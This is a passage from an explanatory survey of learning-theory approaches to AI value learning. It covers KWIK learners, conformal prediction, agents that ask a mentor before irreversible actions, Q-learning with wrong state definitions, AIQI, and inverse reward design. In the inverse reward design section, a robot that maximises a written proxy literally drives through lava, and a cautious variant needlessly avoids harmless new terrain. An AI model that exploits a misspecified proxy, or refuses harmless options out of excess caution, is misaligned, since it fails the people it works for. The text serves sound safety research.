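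Nothing seen so far determines the cost of a road with (0, 0, 1), which lies on the top route. An agent that guesses equal weights estimates the top route at 14 and keeps taking the middle one at 13, so it never discovers that the top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner recognises that it does not know the cost of (0, 0, 1), which gives the agent a reason to try that road. In general, the learner only has to ask about inputs that it cannot build from earlier ones by adding and scaling. With d numbers per road, it has to ask at most d times.

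| What the learner has to learn | Limit on "I don't know" replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule over a finite set of inputs (memorisation) | The number of inputs | 1,024 groups: 1,024 |
| One rule from a finite class (enumeration) | \|H\| − 1 | 90 pairs: 89 |
| The distance to an unknown point in a plane | 3 | 3 |
| The chance that a biased coin lands heads | (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) | ε = δ = 0.05: 738 |
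| A linear function of d numbers, without noise | d | d = 10: 10 |
| A linear function of d numbers, with noise | About d³/ε⁴, leaving out constants and logarithms | d = 10, ε = 0.1: about 10 million |

A learner has to ask more questions when the answers are noisy. In the coin example, one question would be enough if the learner could observe the probability itself. It sees only heads or tails, so it has to average many tosses, and halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number it needs. The same applies to a value learner whose human labellers are inconsistent. For linear functions, *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh and Szita, 2012) later gave an algorithm with a better bound on the number of questions.

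Some simple classes still require a very large number of questions. A conjunction is a rule that requires several conditions to be true at once, such as "armoured, tracked and armed". A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will learn a conjunction over n possible conditions with at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, because the answer "no" does not reveal which condition failed. With 40 possible conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need roughly a million questions. Many everyday concepts look at least roughly like conjunctions, so this is a serious obstacle to using KWIK for human values.

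One response is to allow a few errors. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty, and reports that Sayedi and others relaxed it in 2010 by permitting a fixed number of wrong predictions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) reports that this reduces the number of questions for certain infinite classes. The relaxation is acceptable only if people can tolerate the permitted mistakes.

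### The tanks, with one more vehicle

Taylor and colleagues explain KWIK with the tank story. In a version that spells out the steps, officers want a system to flag Soviet tanks in photographs. The training pictures show Soviet tanks in sunlight and American tanks under clouds. The hypothesis class contains two rules. "Tank type" flags Soviet tanks, and "brightness" flags bright pictures. Both rules fit every training picture.

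After training, the Soviet army introduces an armoured drone carrier, which has no gun but launches armed drones from its roof. The officers cared about tanks because tanks could destroy their vehicles, so they would want the system to flag the carrier too.

| New picture | "Tank type" | "Brightness" | What the system does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, cloud | No flag | No flag | Leaves it unflagged, correctly | Both |
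| American tank, sunlight | No flag | Flag | Asks; an officer answers "no flag" | "Tank type" |
| Soviet tank, cloud | Flag | Removed | Flags it, correctly | "Tank type" |
| Soviet drone carrier, sunlight | No flag | Removed | Leaves it unflagged, wrongly | "Tank type" |

The system asks once, which is the maximum for two rules, and the answer resolves the original ambiguity. It then handles a Soviet tank under cloud correctly, although it has never seen one. But with one rule left, it can never ask again. It classifies the carrier as confidently as it classifies a tank. A KWIK learner sees the correct output only after asking, so it does not find out about the mistake.

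A larger class of rules would help only if some rule consistent with the data so far classified the carrier differently from the others. For example, "has a Soviet gun turret" and "has a Soviet gun turret and tracks" disagree about a vehicle with a Soviet turret and wheels, so the system would ask about that vehicle. Neither rule flags the carrier, so the system does not ask about it.

The order of the pictures also matters. Suppose the carrier appears in sunlight before the American tank does. "Brightness" flags the carrier and "tank type" doesn't, so the system asks. The officer answers "flag", which removes "tank type". The system now flags every American tank on a sunny day, again without asking. The algorithm worked as designed, but because the true rule was missing from the class, the officer's correct answer removed the better of the two rules.

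Suppose that, with the order in the table, an officer notices the missed carrier and enters the label "flag" without being asked. The label contradicts the only surviving rule, so no rules are left. With two possible labels, the system's own questions could never have this result, because it asks only when the surviving rules give both labels, and any answer then agrees with at least one of them. With three labels, a question can eliminate every rule. This happens if the surviving rules give "Soviet" and "American" for a picture and the officer answers "neither".

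Li and colleagues interpret an empty class as a sign that the true rule was never in H, but the enumeration algorithm does not specify what to do next. The learner cannot keep answering "I don't know" indefinitely, because their definition limits the number of those replies even when the true rule is missing from H. In that case, the definition drops the accuracy requirement instead. For a system that acts on human values, most people would probably prefer to keep the accuracy requirement and drop the limit.

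### What it costs to drop realizability

All this happens because realizability fails in the example. An obvious remedy is to include more rules, but this can make the learner ask more often. If the class contains all sixteen rules for the face pictures, then for any kind of picture not yet labelled, half the remaining rules give "happy" and half give "not happy", so the learner has to ask about every kind once. It never makes a mistake, but it only memorises labels, because the label for one kind tells it nothing about another. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a learner with an unrestricted class of rules over photographs would ask about almost every one. Leaving rules out lets the learner generalise, but it can also make the learner confidently wrong if the correct rule is among those left out.

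Li and colleagues left open the case where the true rule is not in the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version in which even the best rule in the class may have some error. They proved that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but also that learning can be much slower, even in simple problems. Taylor and colleagues noted that even for linear rules, the number of labels may be exponential in the number of dimensions. In the standard framework, a noise-free linear problem with 20 dimensions needs at most 20 questions. If the number doubled with each dimension, it would be about a million.

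The agnostic learner is also less accurate. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that it limits its questions by giving answers that can be off by about twice the error allowed for the class. That may be tolerable for a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, such as one that predicts a 70% chance of rain when the true chance is 72%. But "tank type", which is exactly right about tanks, is completely wrong about carriers. Its error there is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an allowance that large permits any answer.

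The same paper drops the requirement that questions eventually stop. Instead, it compares the learner with a competitor that may abstain regularly but makes few mistakes. This suits a changing world better because, if new vehicles keep appearing, a fixed lifetime limit on questions forces the learner to decide some cases without help.

### Expert pools and conformal prediction

Arbital describes a softer form of elimination that uses a pool of 100 prediction programs, called experts, at least one of which is good. Each expert predicts the probability that a human would answer "yes" to a question. If the predictions from experts with good records are all within ε of one another, the system uses one of those predictions. Otherwise it asks the human, then rewards or penalises the experts according to how well they did. A penalised expert can stay in the pool, so one surprising answer does not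 eliminate them all. But the system still asks only when experts disagree, so 100 experts that have all learned from tanks may agree on a wrong answer about the carrier. The guarantees are also hard to extend beyond small pools and linear predictors.

Conformal prediction does not assume that the class contains the true rule. It outputs a set of labels instead of just one. For each possible label, it measures how strange the new picture would look with that label, compared with the labelled pictures it already has, and it leaves out every label that would put the picture among the strangest 5%. An ambiguous picture will usually keep more than one label, and the system can treat that as a reason to ask.

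The set is guaranteed to contain the right label about 95% of the time. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that all orderings of the pictures, old and new, are equally probable. The new picture with its true label is then equally likely to have any rank in strangeness, so it falls among the strangest 5% only about 5% of the time. Pictures of a carrier that entered service after the training pictures were taken can only come late in the sequence, which breaks the assumption.

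Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all pictures. If one picture in a hundred shows a carrier, the system could get every carrier wrong and still meet the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues consider such guarantees insufficient for their purposes because a single error could be highly undesirable. They also describe exchangeability as only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws.

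### Asking before an irreversible mistake

KWIK treats every wrong prediction as a failure. More recent theorems concern agents that act and whose mistakes can be minor or permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round and action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely by itself.

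Kosoy adds an advisor who can act in the agent's place. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and always has at least a small probability of taking the best one. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. As in enumeration, the agent acts on its own only if all the remaining hypotheses agree, but here they must agree that the action is safe.

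The bounds depend on how far ahead the agent cares about rewards. If that horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss per round, compared with the best policy, falls by a factor of ten, and the bound on the number of delegations grows by a factor of ten. Both bounds also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and the true hypothesis must be one of those the agent considers. It also assumes that the reward function is known, which leaves out the central difficulty of value learning, uncertainty about what is good. The agent is uncertain only about how the world works and what the advisor will do.

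*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of possible worlds. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances over all T rounds is the probability of getting through them all. The agent never observes these chances. Its regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds minus its own.

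The paper's first result is that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections and chooses the safe action separately in each, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. In the simplest version of the construction, each wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

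The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that using the mentor's action for one input on another input adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between them. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too flexible. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can produce.

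The agent uses a standard method that gives more weight to policies that match the mentor's answers, and it occasionally asks at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier question on which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The weighting method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with questions go to zero.

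Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with infinitely many states and no second chances. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. As a step towards this, they prove a new version of the catastrophe bound with fewer questions but a slower fall in regret. The terms that depend on T show how much the number of features matters. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

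| Features describing each input | Regret, 2024 bound | Questions, 2024 bound | Regret, 2025 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do much better in practice, but with ten features the theorems guarantee very little after a million rounds. Photographs have far more than ten features unless an earlier stage compresses them well. The theorems are therefore better evidence that safe learning with occasional help is possible in principle than that any particular system will achieve it.

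A KWIK learner asks when its rules disagree, whereas this agent also asks when an input is unlike anything it has asked about before. If the features place the drone carrier far from every picture on which an officer answered "no flag", the agent asks, even if all its policies agree. If they place the carrier next to an ordinary supply truck, the agent does not ask, and local generalization is false for those features. The 2025 paper discusses a similar problem with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, good features would have to place the two far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct such features itself, but it needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar an input is.

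A milder form of realizability also remains, since the known class must contain the mentor's policy, though the mentor need not be optimal. That policy is also fixed in advance. If the officers start using "tank" more broadly, pictures that look just like old ones now need a different answer. The agent reuses the answer from a similar old picture, which the officers would no longer give, and only its occasional random questions can reveal the change.

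## What does Q-learning assume about the world, and what if its states are wrong?

Q-learning needs only rewards and a table with one number for each action in each state. It doesn't need a mentor, a list of hypotheses or a model of the world. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 PhD thesis, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first rigorous proof that the numbers in the table converge to the correct ones.

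### The update rule and its guarantee

The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step. When the agent takes action a in state s, gets a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes that one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

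The "max" ranges over the actions b available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The latest result is 1 + 0.9 · 5 = 5.5, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 5.5 and becomes 2.35.

Watkins and Dayan prove that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 under four conditions:

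- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The average reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and they never change. The rewards also stay within some limit.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

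A step size of 1/n on the nth try meets the last condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares of these terms add up to about 1.64. The infinite sum lets the learner overcome any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes random fluctuations die out.

The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one step: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size α. The cards lie in order with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the starting values. To take an action, a player searches down the deck for a card with the current state and that action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player gets the reward on the card and moves to its next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player searches further down. The best expected score for each state and action equals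 its entry in the current Q-table. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions come to match those of the real world, so the Q-table comes to match the best expected scores in the real world.

In the game, the step size determines how likely each matching card is to supply the result. With step sizes of 1/n, every matching card is equally likely, so the first day counts as much as today. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the newest matching card has a 10% chance, the one before it 9%, and the hundredth newest about 0.0003%. Equal weights are best if all the cards describe the same world, but they give old cards too much weight if the world has changed.

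### Any MDP, but only one list of states

Armstrong included Q-learning among the methods that approximate an ideal because it allows for any Markov decision process. The designer does not have to guess the transition probabilities or the rewards, since the table can hold the correct values for any combination of the two. Realizability therefore holds automatically for transitions and rewards.

The designer still chooses the list of states, and the update rule can never add one. Royal Holloway, the London college where Watkins became a professor, suggests on its Q-learning page that researchers have perhaps not looked closely enough at the assumption that learners inhabit an MDP.

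Suppose the designer of a picture-collecting agent defines its state by the word printed across the picture. The table can then hold any value for pictures with the word "HAPPY", but that value must be the same whether the face in the picture is smiling or not.

### One state, two situations

In a one-step example, the agent can take a picture or skip it. Skipping gives a reward of 0. When the word "HAPPY" appears, photographing a smiling face gives +1 and photographing an unsmiling face gives −1. Each choice ends the episode, so the Q-learning update has no next-state term, and the entry for taking a "HAPPY" picture depends only on past rewards. The first 100 such pictures all show smiles. Then the phone app starts stamping "HAPPY" on everything, and every later picture shows an unsmiling face.

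With plain averaging, the estimate after n unsmiling pictures is (100 − n)/(100 + n). With a fixed step of 0.1, the estimate starts at almost exactly 1, and its distance from −1 shrinks by a tenth each time, so it is about 2 · 0.9ⁿ − 1. If the agent goes on taking the pictures, the estimates are:

| Unsmiling pictures since the change | Plain average | Fixed step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
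| 5 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.76 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 300 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The average takes 100 bad pictures to reach zero, while the fixed-step estimate turns negative after 7. With 10,000 smiling pictures before the change, the average would need 10,000 bad ones, and the fixed-step estimate would still need 7.

The theorem still covers the averaging learner if the world changes only once. The theorem allows any starting values, so the estimate left by the 100 misleading rewards counts as a bad initial guess, and it approaches −1 as long as the agent keeps trying such pictures. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it no longer applies if the rewards keep changing.

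The fixed step also has a drawback: its squares add up to infinity, so the estimate never settles when rewards are noisy. Suppose the staff mistakenly give −1 for one smiling picture in ten, so the true average is 0.8. After 10,000 rewards, the plain average is typically off by about 0.006. The fixed-step estimate keeps fluctuating, with a typical error of about 0.14, so an alternative worth 0.7 would often look better. A step of 0.01 reduces the error to about 0.04, but it takes 69 bad pictures to bring an estimate of 1 below zero. Still, Sutton, Koop and Silver found in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that a learner that keeps adjusting can beat any converging one even when the problem doesn't change.

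### Mixed rewards and missing rewards

No step size lets the agent distinguish "HAPPY" pictures that show smiles from those that do not. Suppose that after the app arrives, three quarters of the "HAPPY" pictures show smiles and the rest do not, in random order. The average settles at 0.5, so the agent takes them all and gets a mean reward of 0.5 per picture. An agent with a separate state for each kind would skip the pictures without smiles and get 0.75. The table does not show this loss, because a kind of picture that always gave a reward of exactly 0.5 would have the same entry.

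A stable table does not show that its states are right, either. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) reports an older result that Q-learning converges with merged states if the agent follows an unchanging policy that tries every action and the world is ergodic. Ergodic roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state, in proportions that settle down in the long run. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence for ergodic environments in which the learner's state does not follow the rules of an MDP. The table converges in both cases, but in the picture example it converges to 0.5, which is wrong for every picture.

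All of this assumes that rewards continue after the change. If the staff score pictures only during training, the estimate stays at 1 and the agent keeps taking unsmiling faces, whatever its step size. Researchers often test trained agents without further learning, as they did with agents trained on the video game CoinRun.

### When merged states do no harm

Merging situations is harmless if the best achievable values are the same in all of them. Suppose γ is 0.5. In situation A, an action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In situation B, the same action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the agent receives 2. The action is worth 1 in both situations, since 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1. If one state covers A and B, the state alone does not determine what happens next, so the result is not an MDP. But once the entry for the later state is correct, every update moves the merged entry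 towards the correct value of 1.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning finds the right values in such cases, even if the world's dynamics change over time, as long as the optimal value of each action depends only on the state. The proof requires the values to be exactly equal and leaves open whether approximate equality is enough. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge without a table, so the 1992 theorem does not cover the neural networks that Google DeepMind later used in a version of Q-learning to play Atari games.

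Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, does allow approximate equality, though for a different purpose. He shows that if the histories merged into each state have nearly the same optimal values, some MDP on those states has a solution that nearly solves the original problem. This limits how many states any problem needs. With two actions, for example, one could divide each action's value into 100 bands and merge histories if both values fall in the same bands. That gives at most 100² = 10,000 states, however complicated the world is. With ten actions the limit is 100¹⁰, so the result is mainly useful when there are few actions.

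The picture example fails this test because the two kinds of picture under "HAPPY" have values of +1 and −1. The test is also hard to apply in advance because it depends on the optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn.

### Learning the states

In feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter introduced in 2009, the agent also learns its states. A map Φ turns the agent's whole history of observations, rewards and actions into a state. The agent looks for a map whose states form a small MDP, then plans or runs a method like Q-learning inside that MDP.

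In the picture example, one candidate map keeps only the printed word, and another keeps the word and the facial expression. Both predict every reward correctly during the first 100 pictures, so a preference for fewer states favours the first. Once pictures of unsmiling faces start to give a reward of −1, only the second still predicts the rewards correctly. The rewards then give the agent a reason to split the state, but only after it has taken some bad pictures.

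A map can sometimes help even if the agent cannot see the face. Suppose the state consists of the word and the reward for the last picture taken. The first unsmiling picture arrives in the state "HAPPY, last reward +1" and earns −1. The second arrives in "HAPPY, last reward −1". The agent has no earlier rewards for that state, so with plain averaging a single reward brings its estimate to −1. The agent learns to skip after two bad pictures instead of a hundred. This works because the change is abrupt and lasting. If smiling and unsmiling faces came in random order, the last reward would not help predict the next one.

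Finding a good map remains unsolved. Hutter writes that it is unclear whether his 2014 results can help design better algorithms. *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds that these results do not explain how to learn the maps, while existing results on learning them do not deal with choosing actions.

### AIQI

The same paper, published by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee in February 2026, describes an agent called Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) that needs no list of states. For each possible action, AIQI uses the entire history to predict its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. Like AIXI, AIQI weights many hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but its hypotheses predict returns instead of the next percept. AIQI then takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

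AIQI cannot calculate a return until H steps after the return starts, so it rotates through N separate predictors, where N is at least H. By the time it uses a predictor again, the return from that predictor's previous turn is complete.

Kim and Lee assume a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of hypotheses contains the correct predictor of returns. This form of realizability is demanding because returns depend on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictors. The class must therefore include a hypothesis that correctly predicts the results of using the class itself. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may use the same device.

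Given the grain of truth, they prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best achievable, with probability 1. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter shows that deterministic agents, including AIXI, cannot meet this standard in general for margins below 1/4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the conditions of the AIQI theorem allow returns over 66 steps, 1,000 levels, 104 predictors and one random action in 1,000. Because the random actions never stop, an AIQI agent with two actions to choose from has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking a fatal one at every step where it is available. This does not count as a failure under the theorem, just as it does not for the exploring versions of AIXI.

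Q-learning also has an advantage over AIQI when learning from somebody else's behaviour. In an example from Kim and Lee, choosing action 1 at every step of an episode earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with action 1 and then switching earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.3. Suppose the person who produced the records completes the sequence only 15% of the times they start it. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 was worth 0.15, so it starts with something else. Q-learning with suitable states would find the better policy from the same records, because the "max" in its update rule values each state by the best action there, whatever the person did next.

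Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with Monte Carlo AIXI on three games originally used to test Monte Carlo AIXI: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it does not search through possible futures. Kim and Lee reduced Monte Carlo AIXI's search on the grid to keep the running time manageable, and they acknowledge that Monte Carlo AIXI can reach the best possible score with far more computing. They also set N equal to H, whereas the theorem requires a larger N, so they did not test the agent that the theorem describes.

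None of these games tests a change of rules. In theory, AIQI can handle one as AIXI does, because a broad enough class includes the predictor "+1 for the first 100 pictures, then −1". Kim and Lee point out that this kind of theory assumes a perfect Bayesian learner, which sets aside practical problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. AIQI's weights also change only when it observes returns, so, like the simple table, it needs somebody to keep scoring the pictures.

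## Can a learner keep every reward function that fits its evidence?

Designers often write a reward function once, check that it produces good behaviour in a few situations, and let the system maximise it from then on. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the system treat this written function, called a proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. The system keeps a probability for every reward function it can consider. A function becomes more probable if behaviour that maximises the proxy also scores well by that function in the situations the designer had in mind.

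In the running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training ground has only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and may drive straight through it if it maximises the proxy reward literally.

### How the proxy becomes evidence

The reward for a route is w · φ, where φ counts how much of each feature the route contains, such as cells of grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Let φ̃ be the average counts for the routes the robot takes on the training ground when it maximises the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if those routes are good by her true weights w:

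P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

The number β measures her skill. If β is 0, she writes proxies at random, and if it is large, she nearly always writes one that works well in training. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about her true weights:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Calculating it exactly would require planning the robot's behaviour under each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample some proxies or use a shortcut that treats the robot as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces in training.

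No route on the training ground crosses lava, so the lava count is 0 in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the weight of lava doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot initially considered weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, it still does after reading Alice's function, even though that function in effect gives lava a weight of 0.

### What the robot does with its uncertainty

Suppose a short cut crosses one cell of lava and saves 2 points of travel. Counting the way round as 0, the short cut is worth:

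| Weight of lava | Value of the short cut |
|---|---|
| −10 | −8 |
| 0 | +2 |
| +10 | +12 |
| Average | +2 |
| Worst case | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average of the reward functions takes the short cut through the lava, as it would under the literal reading, because averaging gives the same plan as using the average weight, which is 0 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the robot's beliefs and choose the route that does best under the worst of them, so the robot avoids the lava.

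Suppose the short cut has a new kind of paving instead, which Alice wouldn't mind. The paving never appeared in training either, so the robot considers the same three weights and avoids the short cut. It loses 2 points on every trip, or 200 over a hundred trips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and note that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

Better prior knowledge would help the averaging robot more than the worst-case one. If unfamiliar ground has a weight of −10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the short cut is worth 2 − 10p on average, and the averaging robot refuses it once p exceeds 20%. The worst-case robot refuses whenever −10 turns up in its sample. If p is 1%, a sample of 10 reward functions includes −10 about 10% of the time, and a sample of 500 includes it more than 99% of the time. The worst-case robot therefore becomes more cautious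 as its sample grows.

The worst case also depends on which option counts as zero. If the short cut counts as 0, the way round is worth +8, −2 or −12. Its worst case is then −12, compared with 0 for the short cut, so the robot takes the short cut and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards need a reference point, and they tested three. The average feature counts from training worked best, which in effect makes familiar terrain the safe default.

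### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot using their method touched lava, and compared it with a robot that maximised the proxy literally.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the new maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This is the same problem as the smile and the caption. If the proxy relies on the wrong sensor, the literal robot goes to the lava, while the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

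The harder versions had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted it to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of each safe terrain, or applied it to the output of a classifier with only those three terrains as classes.

The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one, and in the easy versions it avoided lava reliably. It did about as well with a proxy fitted to the raw numbers. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which assigns every cell to a known terrain before anything evaluates the cell and will probably mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The planner can use the uncertainty only if the earlier stages of the system preserve it.

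The experiments used small grids, and no real designer wrote the proxy rewards. The method also needs realizability, meaning that some weighted sum of the features must represent the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that probably no weighted sum would represent it well if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

Alice's proxy reward function shows only what she considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her proxy penalises price and stops, and in training the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys one.

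The method has the designer choose among a few reward functions, uses inverse reward design to update a probability distribution over her true reward, and repeats. It picks the query with the greatest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction rules out questions she would answer at random whatever her true reward is.

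For instance, suppose the red-eye penalty is equally likely to be $0 or $3, and Alice answers accurately when she has a preference. If both functions select the $7 flight, she chooses between them at random whatever the penalty, so her answer leaves the 1 bit of uncertainty unchanged. If one function selects a $6 red-eye and the other an otherwise similar $8 daytime flight, her answer reveals the penalty, a gain of 1 bit. The original proxy could not supply this information because neither flight is her favourite. With five candidate functions, learning which is best has five possible results, but comparing them in pairs can establish any of 120 rankings.

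Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-shopping task and a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The learner usually considered a million possible reward functions and asked 20 queries, and the researchers scored its plans in 100 new environments. Even small queries chosen at random overtook ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Queries chosen to be informative did better still, and often let the learner identify the true reward function completely.

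In one test, the true reward depended on combinations of features. A learner that allowed for combinations could infer this reward, even from queries about simple weighted sums. Another learner assumed the reward was a simple weighted sum, which excluded the true reward from its hypotheses. It became confident and then performed badly, as expected when realizability fails.

The robot still can't learn about lava by asking Alice. Her answers depend on behaviour in the training environment, so if it has no lava, no query can provide any information about lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer weights for absent features, and suggest having the system design new training environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a partial remedy, in which designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and the system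 combines them as evidence. One environment with lava would be enough to make its weight matter, but somebody has to think of including it. The harmless paving is easier to handle once the robot has met it, because a single answer saves 2 points on every later trip, unless the robot has already used up its questions under a KWIK-style limit.

### What behaviour can never reveal

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Other uncertainty disappears with more varied evidence. For example, a learner can find out a person's attitude to lava by watching what they do when lava is in the way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse kind of uncertainty, which arises because people make mistakes.

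We can model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). Suppose a woman fills an album with smiling faces. She may like smiles and choose well. She may hate smiles and always choose the worst option by her own standards. Or she may want nothing and pick smiling faces by reflex. All three explanations predict the same album, and they predict the same answers to any question, because answering is behaviour too.

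Every reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the pair (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), the person who wants the opposite and plans perversely. If that takes 10 bits, the universal prior makes the reversed explanation only 1,024 times less probable, and no observation can change the ratio. The reflex explanation may be even more probable. Any pair determines the behaviour, and a short program turns the behaviour into a reflex, so the reflex explanation is always close to the shortest.

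A sensible explanation also has to include which choices were mistakes and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. It is still a conjecture that such an account is longer than the reflex explanation, but it is supported by evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what is rational. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, because the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one.

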